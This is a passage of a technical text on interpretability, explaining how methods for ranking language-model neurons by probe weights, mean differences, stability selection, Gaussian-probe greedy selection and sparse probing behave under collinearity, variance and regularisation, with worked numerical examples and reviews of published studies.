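A probe can reach the same accuracy with any of the three versions of the neuron. Without a penalty, the version with the smallest activations gets the largest weight. With either penalty, the unchanged neuron gets the largest weight, and L1 gives the smallest version a weight of zero. The direction of the bias therefore depends on the strength of the penalty and on whether another neuron carries the same signal. Standardising the neurons before training removes this bias, and Zou and Hastie's analysis assumes this step.

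### Weights that the data leave undetermined

When there are more than two labels, the data don't fully determine the weights, even if no neurons are correlated. Adding the same constant c to neuron 1's weight for every label changes every label's score by ch₁. This multiplies the numerator and denominator of each label's probability by exp(ch₁), so the factor cancels and no prediction changes.

The ranking can change even when the predictions don't. With three labels, weights of 2, 0 and −2 for a neuron give the same predictions as 5, 3 and 1, but the mean absolute weight is 1.33 in the first case and 3 in the second. A neuron with a weight of 3 for every label has no effect on any prediction, yet it would rank above a neuron with weights of 2, 0 and −2.

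Plain gradient descent doesn't change the average of a neuron's weights across the labels, because each training word's updates to those weights add up to zero. The average stays at its random starting value unless a penalty moves it.

L1 and L2 resolve the ambiguity differently. Apart from shrinking the weights overall, L2 shifts a neuron's weights until their mean is zero, while L1 shifts them until their median is zero. L1 would not shift the weights 4, 0 and −1, but L2 would shift them to 3, −1 and −2. The neuron therefore has zero importance for the second label under L1 but not under L2. With an even number of labels, L1 can leave some of the ambiguity unresolved. For two labels, the pairs (1, 0), (0.5, −0.5) and (0, −1) have the same L1 penalty. Subtracting each neuron's average weight across the labels before ranking removes the ambiguity without changing any predictions.

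Without a penalty, a probe that can label every training word correctly has no best set of weights, because scaling up weights that do so always improves the fit. With two labels, a score of 1 in favour of the correct label gives it a probability of 73%. Doubling all the weights and the constant raises this to 88%, and multiplying them by ten raises it to 99.995%. With 768 neurons and only a few hundred distinct training words, a linear probe can usually fit any labels perfectly, so its weights would grow for as long as training continued.

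The ranking depends on when training stops, because the weights don't all grow in proportion. When training starts from zero, the weights at first follow the mean differences. Later, most of the change comes from difficult words, because words that the probe already labels with confidence hardly affect the updates. Stopping early acts much like a strong L2 penalty. Stańczak and colleagues used early stopping as regularisation, in addition to the elastic net. They held out 10% of the training data and allowed at most 2,000 passes through the rest, with a patience of 50.

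Any positive L2 penalty gives the weights a finite optimum. If the penalty is very weak, however, the optimum may be so far from the initial weights that training stops long before reaching it, in which case the stopping time still affects the ranking.

### The grid search on English part of speech

Dalvi and colleagues chose their penalty by training probes for English part of speech with all 81 combinations of nine strengths for each term. The next table shows the accuracy when only one term was active.

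| Strength | L1 alone | L2 alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94.01% | 94.01% |
| 0.0000001 | 94.01% | 94.01% |
| 0.000001 | 93.95% | 94.01% |
| 0.00001 | 93.41% | 94.01% |
| 0.0001 | 90.87% | 93.99% |
| 0.001 | 82.80% | 93.71% |
| 0.01 | 47.73% | 91.28% |
| 0.1 | 14.30% | 80.51% |
| 1 | 14.30% | 14.30% |

With the L1 and L2 strengths both at the chosen setting of 0.00001, accuracy was 93.40%. Raising only the L1 strength to 0.01 reduced it to 47.73%.

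Dalvi and colleagues describe the differences in accuracy as minimal for regularisation strengths below 0.0001. The chosen setting lowers accuracy by 0.61 points, which is small compared with 94% but about a quarter of the probe's lead over the word-by-word baseline.

Almost all of that loss comes from L1, since adding L2 at the same strength lowers accuracy by only another 0.01 points. When the two strengths are equal, L1 shrinks any weight below 0.5 in magnitude more strongly than L2 does, so the chosen elastic net may have behaved much like L1 alone. This may also be why Fan and colleagues, who gave both terms a strength of 0.01, found elastic-net rankings closer to L1 rankings than to L2 ones.

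The grid shows how the penalty affects accuracy, but Dalvi and colleagues did not report how it affects the ranking. Fifteen of the 81 combinations have an accuracy between 93.93% and 94.01%, and the top neurons could differ between any of them because redundant neurons can swap places without affecting accuracy, as they can with different random seeds. To check, a researcher would have to save the weights from all fifteen probes and compare their top neurons.

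Stańczak and colleagues ran a similar grid search and reported that their probe was "not very sensitive" to the two regularisation strengths unless these were extreme, which they presented as agreeing with Dalvi and colleagues. Their result concerns the probe's performance, which mattered to them because they selected neurons by how well the probe predicted, not by the size of its weights. It therefore does not answer the objection that a weight-based ranking depends on regularisation.

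### Stability selection

Instead of relying on one penalty and one dataset, a researcher can look for neurons that the probe selects under many different conditions. Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2008), in *Stability Selection*, proposed a general method for this. Applied to neurons, it has four steps:

1. Draw a random half of the training words.
2. Train L1 probes on this half with a range of penalty strengths, and record which neurons get a non-zero weight at each strength.
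3. Repeat this for about 100 random halves, and calculate how often each neuron is selected at each strength.
4. Keep the neurons whose highest selection frequency exceeds a cutoff, usually between 0.6 and 0.9.

Neurons can also be ranked by these frequencies. Plotting the frequencies against the penalty's strength gives what Meinshausen and Bühlmann call a stability path.

Meinshausen and Bühlmann tested stability selection on 115 samples of a bacterium, using the activity of 4,088 genes to predict vitamin B2 production. They shuffled the values of all but six genes across the samples, which removed any real relation between the shuffled genes and production. In an ordinary L1 regression, only three of the six stood out from the shuffled genes, and the model with the penalty chosen by cross-validation included 14 shuffled genes. With stability selection, at least four of the six stood out.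 When they also varied the penalty on each gene at random, all six ranked above every shuffled gene.

They also derived a limit on the expected number of false selections:

expected false selections ≤ q² / ((2π − 1)p)

where p is the number of neurons, π is the cutoff, and q is the average number of neurons selected in one random half across the whole range of penalties. With 768 neurons and a cutoff of 0.9, the limit is 0.94 if each half selects 24 neurons, but 16 if it selects 100.

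The guarantee is hard to apply to neurons because it assumes that the irrelevant neurons are statistically interchangeable, whereas in a real network some are more closely correlated with the relevant neurons than others. Meinshausen and Bühlmann accept that real data may violate this assumption, although the limit held up well in their tests. The definition of a "false" selection also causes difficulty. It means a neuron whose true weight is zero, so a neuron that only cancels noise is a correct selection, and an informative neuron is a false one if the others fully cover its contribution.

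Correlated neurons also split the selections between them, much as they split the weight. If L1 picks one of two near-copies at random each time, each will have a selection frequency of about 0.5, and a cutoff of 0.6 will exclude both. Faletto and Bien simulated ten noisy copies of a strong signal, ten weaker independent inputs and 80 irrelevant ones. Any of the ten copies would have been the best single predictor, but they were selected less often than many of the weaker inputs. Stability selection also predicted worse than ordinary L1 regression for most numbers of selected inputs.

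Faletto and Bien address this problem by counting how often L1 selects at least one member of a group. A group of near-copies then gets a high frequency even if L1 selects different members on different runs. The researcher has to define the groups first, for example by clustering neurons according to their correlations, and the method ranks groups instead of individual neurons.

The extra computation is manageable for linear probes. If training time is proportional to the number of words, training on 100 half-sized datasets takes about 50 times as long as training on one full dataset. *On the Selection Stability of Stability Selection and Its Applications* (2024) extends the method by measuring how similar the selected sets are across samples, and uses this measure to find a penalty that gives high stability with as little loss of accuracy as possible.

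### Tracing the ranking across penalties

A check that takes less work keeps the dataset fixed and varies only the penalty. The researcher trains probes over a grid of L1 and L2 strengths, discards those whose held-out accuracy is more than, say, half a percentage point below the best, and compares the top neurons of the rest. If a neuron is in the top 50 for only some of these probes, its rank depends on a choice of penalty that can't be made on accuracy alone.

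The result depends on the range of L2 strengths tested. In the 20-neuron example, every strength from 0 to 1 ranks the ten weak neurons first, and accuracy falls by only about half a point over that range. Yet any one of the other ten neurons predicts the label better than all the weak neurons together. A researcher who tested only this range would not find the error by comparing rankings, but would find it by training a new probe on each set of ten.

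## Selecting neurons by how well a probe predicts

In the 20-neuron example, training a new probe on each set of ten would reveal an error that comparing the rankings could miss. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues proposed selecting neurons by this kind of test from the start, so that the selection doesn't depend on the size of the weights.

### The argument for predictive performance

Their case against weights takes only a few sentences, and it has five steps:

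1. The aim of intrinsic probing is to find the subset of neurons that best predicts a property on held-out words.
2. A researcher can score subsets in many ways, and using the size of a linear probe's weights is one of them.
3. Those weights are sensitive to collinearity, variance and regularisation.
4. A score based on predictive performance, such as held-out log-likelihood, should be more robust.
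5. Scoring many subsets by performance is practical only with a probe that needs no retraining for each subset, and Dalvi and colleagues' linear probe is not of this kind.

Torroba Hennigen and colleagues rightly hedge the fourth step with "we suspect", because it doesn't follow from the third. The three factors that make weights unreliable might also affect performance, so performance may be no more reliable. The paper also doesn't define "robust". Its experiments compare two kinds of word representation, and its main text reports no head-to-head test against a weight-based ranking.

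### Greedy selection and its cost

The aim is to find the set of at most k neurons with the highest held-out log-likelihood. Since nobody can test every subset, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues use greedy selection:

1. Fit a probe on each neuron alone, and keep the neuron with the highest held-out log-likelihood.
2. Fit a probe on that neuron together with each of the others, and keep the best pair.
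3. Continue adding one neuron at a time until the set has k neurons.

Choosing 50 of BERT's 768 neurons takes 768 fits in the first round, 767 in the second and 719 in the last, for a total of 37,175. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues give a rounder figure of 38,400 (50 × 768). Stańczak and colleagues report 37,893, which is the total for 51 rounds.

This is far fewer than the 10⁷⁹ possible subsets of size 50, but at one minute per fit the search would still take 26 days for a single property in a single language. Reusing one trained linear probe would avoid the repeated fitting, but Dalvi and colleagues' experiments showed that a probe trained on all the neurons does badly when most of them are masked.

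### The Gaussian probe

Torroba Hennigen and colleagues solved the cost problem with a different classifier. Their Gaussian probe describes the activations for each label by a mean vector and a covariance matrix. To classify a word, it computes how probable the word's activations are under each label's Gaussian, multiplies by how common the label is, and divides by the total over all labels:

p(label | h) = p(h | label) p(label) / Σ p(h | other label) p(other label)

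where the sum includes the label itself. Statisticians call this quadratic discriminant analysis.

Fitting the probe once on all 768 activations provides a probe for every subset of them, because if the activations follow a multivariate Gaussian, any subset does too. The subset's mean is the matching part of the full mean vector, and its covariance matrix consists of the matching rows and columns of the full matrix. To get a probe for neurons 3, 40 and 317, the researcher copies out three means and a 3 × 3 block of covariances for each label. Greedy selection still has to evaluate 37,175 subsets.

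Unlike a linear probe, this probe also fits a separate covariance matrix for each label, so it can use a neuron even if the neuron's average activation is the same for both labels. Suppose a neuron has a mean activation of 0 for both singular and plural nouns, but a standard deviation of 1 for singular nouns and 3 for plural ones. The Gaussian probe can reach 74% accuracy by labelling extreme activations plural, while the ideal weight in a logistic regression on the same neuron is zero. So when the Gaussian probe and a weight-based ranking choose different neurons, the cause may be the type of classifier rather than the choice to rank by performance or by weights.

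Fitting everything at once takes 296,064 parameters per label for BERT, and some labels have very little data. The Irish training set, for example, contains 177 plural words. A covariance matrix for 768 neurons has no inverse if it is estimated from only 177 words, and without an inverse the Gaussian density does not exist.

Torroba Hennigen and colleagues therefore combine the data with a prior, a starting assumption about the means and covariances. The prior's covariance matrix has each neuron's observed variance on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. It has about as much weight as one extra word of data, which is enough to make the estimated covariance matrix invertible.

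### The 36-language study

In 2020, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues applied this probe to grammatical properties such as tense, case and gender in 36 languages. They compared the last layer of multilingual BERT with fastText, an older system that gives each word one vector of 300 numbers regardless of context. They selected 50 neurons for each property. The study took under three days on one graphics processor.

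On average, about 10 neurons were enough to encode a property in fastText, and about 35 in BERT. With two neurons, fastText reached a normalised mutual information of 0.306, roughly twice BERT's. With 50 neurons, the gap narrowed to 0.053. But BERT encoded animacy, gender and number better than fastText, and its information was more concentrated than fastText's in the Indic languages.

Torroba Hennigen and colleagues conclude that fastText concentrates grammatical information and BERT disperses it. Part of the difference may be due to vector size, because 10 of fastText's 300 neurons is 3.3% and 35 of BERT's 768 is 4.6%.

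The figure of 35 also depends on the probe. For each number of neurons, the study reports the best score reached with that many or fewer, because the raw score often fell as neurons were added. This curve flattens either when the remaining neurons add no information or when the Gaussian probe can't use what they add. Later results from Stańczak and colleagues suggest that the probe's limits were part of the reason it flattened. On all 768 BERT neurons, across 29 combinations of language and property, a linear probe averaged 95% accuracy and the Gaussian probe 87%. The 2020 study shows that a probe can predict a property fairly well from a few dozen neurons, but its count isn't a reliable estimate of how many neurons encode the property.

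### Collinearity

Greedy selection does well on the 20-neuron example, in which ten good neurons are strongly correlated with one another and ten weak ones are independent. The next table shows the accuracy of a new ideal probe on the ten neurons each method selects.

| Method | Neurons selected | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Largest weights | Ten weak | 62.4% |
| Largest mean differences | Ten good | 70.0% |
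| Greedy selection | Two good, eight weak | 72.1% |

The first round selects a good neuron, which gives 69.1% accuracy. A second good neuron raises accuracy to 69.6%, slightly more than a weak one would. A third good neuron would add less than a weak one, because the first two already supply most of its information. The result is the best possible set of ten neurons.

Greedy selection also ranks noise-cancelling neurons more sensibly than weights do. In the pair with a correlation of 0.9, neuron 2 carries no information alone, yet its weight of −4.74 ranks it above an independent neuron that allows 97.7% accuracy by itself. Greedy selection picks the independent neuron first, then neuron 1, then neuron 2, which improves prediction only once neuron 1 is in the set.

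A neuron that only cancels noise in other neurons can still rank above one that carries the signal. When neurons 1 and 2 both carry the signal and neuron 3 only cancels their noise, greedy selection takes neuron 1, then neuron 3, then neuron 2. This is the right order for building a small predictive set, but a researcher would be wrong to call neuron 3 a "number neuron" because it ranks second.

### Variance

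Rescaling a neuron doesn't change the Gaussian probe's predictions. Multiplying a neuron's activations by 10 divides its density under every label by 10, and this factor cancels in the formula for p(label | h). The prior doesn't change this result, because Torroba Hennigen and colleagues set it from the observed means and variances, which change along with the activations. A fixed prior, such as a variance of 1 for every neuron, would make the predictions depend on scale.

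Extreme values, however, can hide how well a neuron predicts. In the earlier example of a massive activation, a neuron allows 69% accuracy, but one noun in 1,000 has an activation of 10,000 regardless of its label. Those few values raise the Gaussian probe's estimate of the standard deviation from 1 to about 316. A mean difference of 1 is negligible at that scale, so the probe gives every ordinary noun a probability of almost exactly 50%. Greedy selection would pass over the neuron, and a weight-based ranking would also place it near the bottom.

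Selecting independent neurons by performance is no more stable than selecting them by weight, because both measures are noisy when the sample is limited. In the earlier example, two independent neurons have ideal weights of 0.10 and 0.08. For a neuron with a weight w this small, knowing its activation raises the log-likelihood by an average of about w²/8 per word, but the gain varies from word to word with a standard deviation of about w/2. The weaker neuron would therefore perform better about 41% of the time with 1,000 validation words, 24% with 10,000 and 1% with 100,000. Ranking the two neurons by weight, with the same numbers of training words, gives the wrong order 42%, 24% and 1% of the time.

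Near-ties are also common in greedy selection. In the second round of the 20-neuron example, a good neuron beats a weak one by about a tenth of a percentage point, and few validation sets are large enough to detect that margin reliably. Choosing the weak neuron instead can affect every later round, because each choice depends on the neurons already in the set. Prediction suffers little, since one good neuron and nine weak ones allow 72.0% instead of 72.1%, but the list of neurons can change considerably.

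Held-out data help rule out useless neurons. A neuron that gets a sizeable weight by chance in training will, on average, lower the log-likelihood of held-out words, which can't be seen from the weight alone.

### Regularisation

The Gaussian probe has no penalty on its weights, but its prior regularises it, so a different prior could select different neurons. A prior strong enough to force all the correlations to zero would make the probe treat the neurons as independent. A neuron that only cancels noise would then contribute nothing, and greedy selection would not favour it. A strong L2 penalty on a linear probe similarly moves its weights towards what each neuron contributes alone.

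The prior that Torroba Hennigen and colleagues use hardly affects the correlations, but it can greatly shrink the variances. According to their formulas, the estimated variances for a label with N training words are about N / (N + 1,540) times the observed ones, where 1,540 comes from BERT's 768 neurons. The next table applies this to grammatical number in two of their languages.

| Language and label | Training words | Estimated variance as a share of the observed |
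|---|---|---|
| English, singular | 55,978 | 97% |
| English, plural | 12,599 | 89% |
| Irish, singular | 1,181 | 43% |
| Irish, plural | 177 | 10% |

If the code follows the printed formulas, the Irish plural Gaussian is much too narrow. The probe would then be overconfident and count activations far from the mean as evidence for "singular", even on neurons unrelated to number. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues use standard settings from the statistical literature and don't report how the selected neurons change under different ones. Their objection that weights depend on regularisation therefore applies, in a milder form, to their own method.

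### What greedy selection leaves out

Two neurons can be informative together when neither is informative alone. Suppose both have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 among both singular and plural nouns, but their correlation is 0.9 among plural nouns and −0.9 among singular ones. Either neuron alone allows 50% accuracy. With both, the Gaussian probe can reach 86% by checking whether the two activations have the same sign. Greedy selection evaluates one addition at a time, and adding either neuron first doesn't improve accuracy, so it never tests the two together. A weight-based ranking would miss them too, since a linear probe can't use them.

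Greedy selection can also be slow to find a good combination. In the example with neurons A, B and C, where A − B gives the label exactly, it picks C first because C is the best single neuron, then adds A and finally B. It reaches 100% accuracy with three neurons, although A and B would have been enough. A search that could also drop neurons would then remove C.

Greedy selection also ranks redundant neurons low, which is a larger problem for anyone who wants a complete list. If it continued through all 20 neurons in the earlier example, it would pick two good neurons, then the ten weak ones, and then the other eight good ones. Those eight would rank below the weak neurons, even though each gives 69% accuracy alone and each weak neuron gives only 54%. As a ranking of how informative each neuron is, this is nearly as misleading as the order by weight.

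Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in their method of selecting small sets of neurons. They suggest iterative pruning, which removes the selected neurons from the data and repeats the search until the remaining neurons no longer predict the property.

The Gaussian assumption also makes the probe miss some informative neurons. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues show that two fastText dimensions are informative about grammatical number in Portuguese, but their joint distribution is clearly not Gaussian. Their probe didn't favour this pair, and they found it only by fitting a more flexible distribution. They expect a better model of the activations to give a better probe.

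### One linear probe for many subsets

Stańczak and colleagues, including all three researchers behind the Gaussian probe, dropped the Gaussian assumption and returned to a linear classifier. They trained it on random subsets of neurons instead of complete vectors, so that one set of weights would work reasonably well for any subset.

Their model treats the subset C as a hidden variable and averages over all its possible values:

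p(label | h) = Σ p(label | C, h) p(C)

The sum has 2⁷⁶⁸ terms, so they maximise a lower bound on its logarithm instead, using a second distribution q(C) from which they can draw subsets. Each training step works roughly as follows:

1. Draw five subsets of neurons from q.
2. For each subset, set all other activations to zero and compute the log-likelihood of the correct labels.
3. Adjust the probe's weights to raise the average log-likelihood.
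4. Adjust q so that subsets that predict well become more likely, with an extra term that rewards q for staying spread out.

They tried two forms of q. Poisson sampling includes or excludes each neuron by an independent, weighted coin toss. Conditional Poisson sampling first draws the size of the subset, with every size equally likely, and then draws the neurons. The difference matters for small subsets. If each neuron has an even chance of inclusion, Poisson sampling selects about 384 neurons and almost never fewer than 330, so the probe gets little training on subsets of ten.

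Stańczak and colleagues compared the probes on 100 random subsets of BERT's neurons at each subset size. The next table gives the average normalised mutual information for 29 language-property pairs across six languages.

| Probe | 10 neurons | 50 | 100 | 250 | 500 | All 768 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional Poisson | 0.04 | 0.18 | 0.31 | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| Poisson | −0.18 | 0.03 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
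| Linear, trained on all neurons | −0.28 | −0.18 | −0.06 | 0.24 | 0.59 | 0.78 |
| Gaussian | −0.15 | −1.20 | −3.97 | −61.70 | −413.80 | −1,067.08 |

The conditional Poisson probe was the only one with a positive average at ten neurons. The Gaussian probe's averages were so low because log-likelihood heavily penalises confident errors. The Gaussian probe was still more accurate at ten neurons, at 69%, compared with 66% for conditional Poisson and 51% for the linear probe, and it stayed ahead of both up to 250 neurons. It also had higher mutual information than conditional Poisson in half of their comparisons at ten neurons, so a minority of very bad results pulled its average down.

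Stańczak and colleagues compared how well four probes cope with missing neurons. They drew the subsets in this comparison at random, and where they did select neurons, they used predictive performance for every probe. They state that they did not use the linear probe's weights to rank neurons, so its score of −0.28 is not evidence against ranking neurons by weight, as Dalvi and colleagues do, even though the paper labels this baseline with Dalvi and colleagues' names. The linear probe's low scores again reflect the masking problem.

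A single probe trained for all subsets can predict less well than one trained on each subset. For six of the properties, Stańczak and colleagues also trained a new probe on every subset, and at 50 neurons these averaged 0.36, compared with 0.21 for conditional Poisson on the same properties. With all 768 neurons, the ordinary linear probe also did better than either of the new ones, at 0.78 compared with 0.71. This loss would not affect greedy selection if it were the same for every subset, but if the shared weights suit some neurons better than others, the selection could favour those neurons for that reason alone.

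The new probe also has two sensitivities that the Gaussian probe avoided. Stańczak and colleagues train it with an elastic net, so the scale of the activations can matter, although a penalty of 0.00001 is weak. The probe also represents a missing neuron by an activation of zero, which is an extreme value for a neuron whose activations are usually around 5. Standardising the activations first would deal with both problems.

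When Stańczak and colleagues used the probes for greedy selection, the Gaussian probe performed slightly better than conditional Poisson for small sets of neurons but much worse for larger ones. Conditional Poisson beat the linear probe at every size. They recommend the plain Poisson version for large studies because it takes less compute to train. *Probing the Emergence of Cross-lingual Alignment during LLM Training* (2024) applies this approach, again with greedy search, to three multilingual BLOOM models with up to 1.7 billion parameters.

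### Sparse probing

Gurnee and colleagues used k-sparse probes, which are linear classifiers with at most k non-zero weights. They trained these probes for over 100 properties on the feed-forward neurons of seven Pythia models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Whatever method they used to choose the k neurons, they then trained a new logistic regression on those neurons alone and tested it on held-out data, so masking doesn't affect the final score.

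They propose two ways of choosing the neurons. One, optimal sparse probing, is the exact search described earlier. Its proof of optimality covers only the 50 neurons with the largest mean differences and one strength of L2 penalty. They also stop the search after a minute, a limit it often reaches for larger k.

Adaptive thresholding suits larger sets. It trains a probe, keeps the neurons with the largest absolute weights, retrains on those, and repeats until k remain. The retraining can repair some of the damage from dilution. In the 20-neuron example, going from 20 neurons to 10 in a single step would keep the ten weak ones, which allow 62.4% accuracy. Removing one neuron at a time leaves five good and five weak neurons, which allow 71.5%. The first five neurons removed are good ones, but each removal raises the weights of the good neurons that remain. Once only five good neurons are left,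 they outweigh the weak ones, so the last five neurons removed are weak.

Gurnee and colleagues compared several selection methods using the F1 score, which combines the share of a probe's positive predictions that are correct with the share of true cases it finds. Probes using a single neuron averaged 0.57 when the neuron was chosen at random and 0.83 when it was chosen by mean difference. With eight neurons, random choice reached 0.76 and mean difference 0.89. Selecting by what appear to be the weights of an L1 probe was slightly worse than mean difference for one neuron (0.82) and slightly better for eight (0.91), where it also scored slightly higher than optimal sparse probing (0.90).

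The gap between chosen and random neurons is much wider here than in Durrani and colleagues' tests with about 500 neurons, which supports using small sets to test a ranking. But for most methods, Gurnee and colleagues first kept only the 1,024 neurons with the largest mean differences in each layer, so a neuron that only cancels noise would probably never reach the later stages.

Probes for some properties needed only a few neurons. Gurnee and colleagues found three neurons that responded to the phrase "social security". Each also responded to many unrelated phrases, but the sum of their activations almost perfectly separated "social security" from phrases containing only one of its words. But when they probed for whether a statement was false, accuracy kept improving until it reached 90% with about 1,024 neurons. They suspect that this probe detected signs of an unexpected ending rather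 than falsehood itself.

They also checked whether single neurons were sensible units to select. In the early layers of one model, they compared the 50 best neurons for recognising compound words with the 50 best coordinates after randomly mixing the axes. The neurons predicted better, which suggests that properties line up with single feed-forward neurons to some extent.

### Sparse probing on autoencoder features

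Since 2025, researchers have often applied sparse probing to the features of a sparse autoencoder instead of to neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that converts an activation vector into a much longer, mostly zero vector, then reconstructs the original from it. Researchers hope that each entry in the longer vector, called a feature, corresponds to one recognisable concept.

*SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for sparse autoencoders, includes sparse probing. The reasoning, according to *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026), is that if a probe is accurate with very few features, the concept it predicts corresponds to a small number of features. *Feature Hedging* (2025) focuses on the strictest version, in which a single feature is the classifier.

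Most of this work selects features without greedy search. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, choose the features with the largest mean differences, as does *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025). *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes choosing 1, 20 or 100 features by the mutual information between each feature and the label. All three score features one at a time and then train a probe on the selected set. These methods can therefore select near-copies, which greedy selection would avoid, but they need much less computation when there are tens of thousands of features or more.

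*ESSI* (2026) is a method for finding the features that match a visual concept. It takes an ordered list of features and looks for the smallest number, counted from the top, that gives a probe 95% of the held-out accuracy of a probe on all the features. To save time it uses a binary search, which assumes that accuracy never falls as features are added. This assumption can fail, so the method records every size it tests to let researchers check.

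Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether autoencoder features improve probing. For each of 113 classification tasks, they trained several standard probes on a language model's raw activations and others on selected autoencoder features, then picked the probe that did best on validation data. With plenty of balanced data, they picked an autoencoder probe for 14 tasks, but including these probes among the candidates slightly lowered average performance on test data. So on at least some tasks, the probe with the best validation score was not the best on new data, and the same can happen each time greedy selection picks a neuron.

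On real language models, nobody knows which features the network uses, so a low score could come from the autoencoder or the labels. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) avoids this ambiguity with artificial activations built from known features. The best autoencoder reached an F1 score of about 0.88 at detecting them, while linear probes trained directly on the activations averaged 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features. Even a perfect method of selecting among an autoencoder's features can't recover information the autoencoder has lost.

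## What happens when the rankings are compared

Antverg and Belinkov tested Torroba Hennigen and colleagues' method directly against a weight-based ranking, which the original paper had not done. They began with a problem in how both earlier groups had tested their rankings. Each group used a probe to rank the neurons, gave the same kind of probe only the top k neurons, and used its accuracy to measure the ranking's quality. But that accuracy also depends on how good the probe is.

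### Separating the probe from the ranking

Suppose a linear probe and a Gaussian probe each learn from the top 50 neurons of two rankings, with these results:

| | Weight-based ranking | Gaussian ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 84% | 80% |
| Gaussian probe | 91% | 88% |

Both probes do better with the weight-based ranking than with the Gaussian one. When each ranking is scored with the probe that produced it, the Gaussian ranking scores higher, 88% to 84%, but only because the Gaussian probe is the better classifier.

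Antverg and Belinkov avoided this confound by training both kinds of probe on the neurons from every ranking. They used three ranking methods: weight-based ranking, the Gaussian probe's greedy selection, and mean-difference ranking, which they introduced. They also reversed each ranking, so that the supposedly worst neurons came first, and added a random one, for a total of seven rankings and 14 combinations of probe and ranking. For each combination, they trained probes on the first k neurons, for k up to 150.

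The data came from Arabic, Bulgarian, English, Finnish, French, Hindi, Russian, Spanish and Turkish, and covered 13 attributes such as tense, gender and part of speech. Not every attribute was available in every language, so there were 52 pairs of language and attribute. Taking activations from layers 2, 7 and 12 of multilingual BERT gave 156 configurations. Repeating the experiments on XLM-R, a multilingual model related to RoBERTa, gave very similar results.

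### Mean-difference ranking

Mean-difference ranking doesn't use a probe. For each label z, the researcher averages the activations of all the words with that label, which gives a vector q(z). Neuron j's score is

r(j) = Σ |q(z)ⱼ − q(z′)ⱼ|

where the sum runs over all pairs of labels. With two labels, the score is simply the absolute difference between the two averages. If a neuron's averages for masculine, feminine and neuter nouns are 0, 1 and 3, its score is 1 + 3 + 2 = 6. The method is very fast, since it only involves averaging and sorting.

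With many labels, the sum favours neurons that divide the labels evenly. With ten parts of speech, for example, a neuron that averages 1 for nouns and 0 for everything else scores 9, because only nine pairs of labels differ. A neuron that averages 1 for five parts of speech and 0 for the other five scores 25. The noun neuron would need to average about 2.8 for nouns to match it. A neuron that identifies one label very well can therefore rank below one that only separates two broad groups.

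### When a bad ranking beats a good one

Antverg and Belinkov found three patterns in the accuracies. In almost half of the configurations, all three rankings led to better accuracy than random neurons, and random neurons did better than the reversed rankings, as one would hope.

In the second pattern, the Gaussian probe was so much better than the linear one that, beyond a certain number of neurons, it was more accurate with random neurons, or even with a reversed ranking, than the linear probe was with its own best neurons. Scoring each ranking with its own probe would therefore have made even a reversed Gaussian ranking look better than the linear one.

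The third pattern was the opposite. The Gaussian probe's accuracy was mediocre, began to fall as neurons were added, and sometimes dropped below the accuracy of always guessing the most common label. The linear probe did better with random neurons or a reversed ranking than the Gaussian probe did with its own ranking. The probable cause is that in some datasets few or none of the informative neurons have a Gaussian distribution, a limitation Torroba Hennigen and colleagues had already noticed.

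The division into three patterns is partly a choice, because Antverg and Belinkov grouped the configurations with an algorithm that returns as many groups as the researcher requests, and they requested three. The individual cases show the confound however they are grouped.

All three methods generally place informative neurons above uninformative ones. With either probe, each ranking did significantly better than random neurons, and random neurons did significantly better than the reversed ranking. These tests probably overstate the certainty somewhat, because they compared results across all 156 configurations, which include three layers' activations for the same words.

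### The crossover

Rankings can only be compared fairly if the probe is kept fixed. Using a linear probe, Antverg and Belinkov found that the Gaussian ranking did better on small sets of neurons than the ranking from the probe's own weights. In their significance tests, the Gaussian ranking was ahead at 10 neurons, and the weight-based ranking was ahead at 50 and 150. Mean-difference ranking gave decent results but was usually behind the other two.

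Collinearity could explain the first half of this crossover. In the 20-neuron example, the ten neurons with the largest weights give 62.4% accuracy, compared with 72.1% for the ten chosen by greedy selection. With 11 neurons, the accuracies are 72.3% and 72.4%. The weight-based ranking puts the ten weak neurons first, but its eleventh neuron is one of the good ones, and a single good neuron carries most of the correlated group's information. Dilution therefore lowers accuracy most when the set is too small to include any neuron from a correlated group.

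Antverg and Belinkov suggest two reasons why the weight-based ranking then moves ahead of greedy selection. Greedy selection tests every possible set of one neuron, but as the set grows it tests a smaller share of the possible sets, so it is more likely to miss the best ones. It also misses some informative neurons because their activations aren't Gaussian.

A third explanation is that the two probes can use different information. The Gaussian probe can use a neuron whose variance differs between labels, or a pair whose correlation differs, but a linear probe can't use either. Some of the neurons that help the Gaussian probe may therefore be useless to the linear one. The significance tests fit this explanation, because the Gaussian probe did better with its own ranking than with the weight-based one at all three sizes, including 150 neurons. The crossover appears only when the linear probe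 scores the rankings, so the results show only that the Gaussian ranking is worse at large sizes for a linear probe.

The comparison also changes both the classifier and the ranking criterion, since the weight-based ranking uses a linear classifier's weights and the Gaussian ranking uses a different classifier's performance. To isolate the effect of using weights, a researcher would have to compare a ranking by a linear probe's weights with a greedy selection based on the performance of newly trained linear probes. Ranking all 768 neurons greedily takes 768 × 769 / 2, or 295,296, fits, far fewer than the 768! that Antverg and Belinkov gave as their reason for dismissing greedy selection with a linear probe. Choosing only the first 50 takes 37,175 fits, which is still a lot for 156 configurations but would be possible for a few of them.

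### Selectivity and memorisation

The Gaussian probe was significantly more accurate than the linear probe on six of the seven rankings with 10 neurons, and on five with 50 or 150 neurons. To find out why, Antverg and Belinkov measured selectivity, which Hewitt and Liang define as a probe's accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on random ones. Each distinct word gets one random label, so if "house" gets label 3, it has label 3 everywhere in the corpus. A probe can predict these labels only by recognising the word and remembering its label, so a probe that does well on them has the capacity to memorise.

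In every configuration and with every ranking, the linear probe was more selective than the Gaussian probe once the number of neurons passed a certain point. This is unsurprising because the Gaussian probe fits many more values, which gives it far more capacity to memorise particular words. With 150 neurons, it fits 150 means and 11,325 variances and covariances per label, while the linear probe fits 151 parameters per label.

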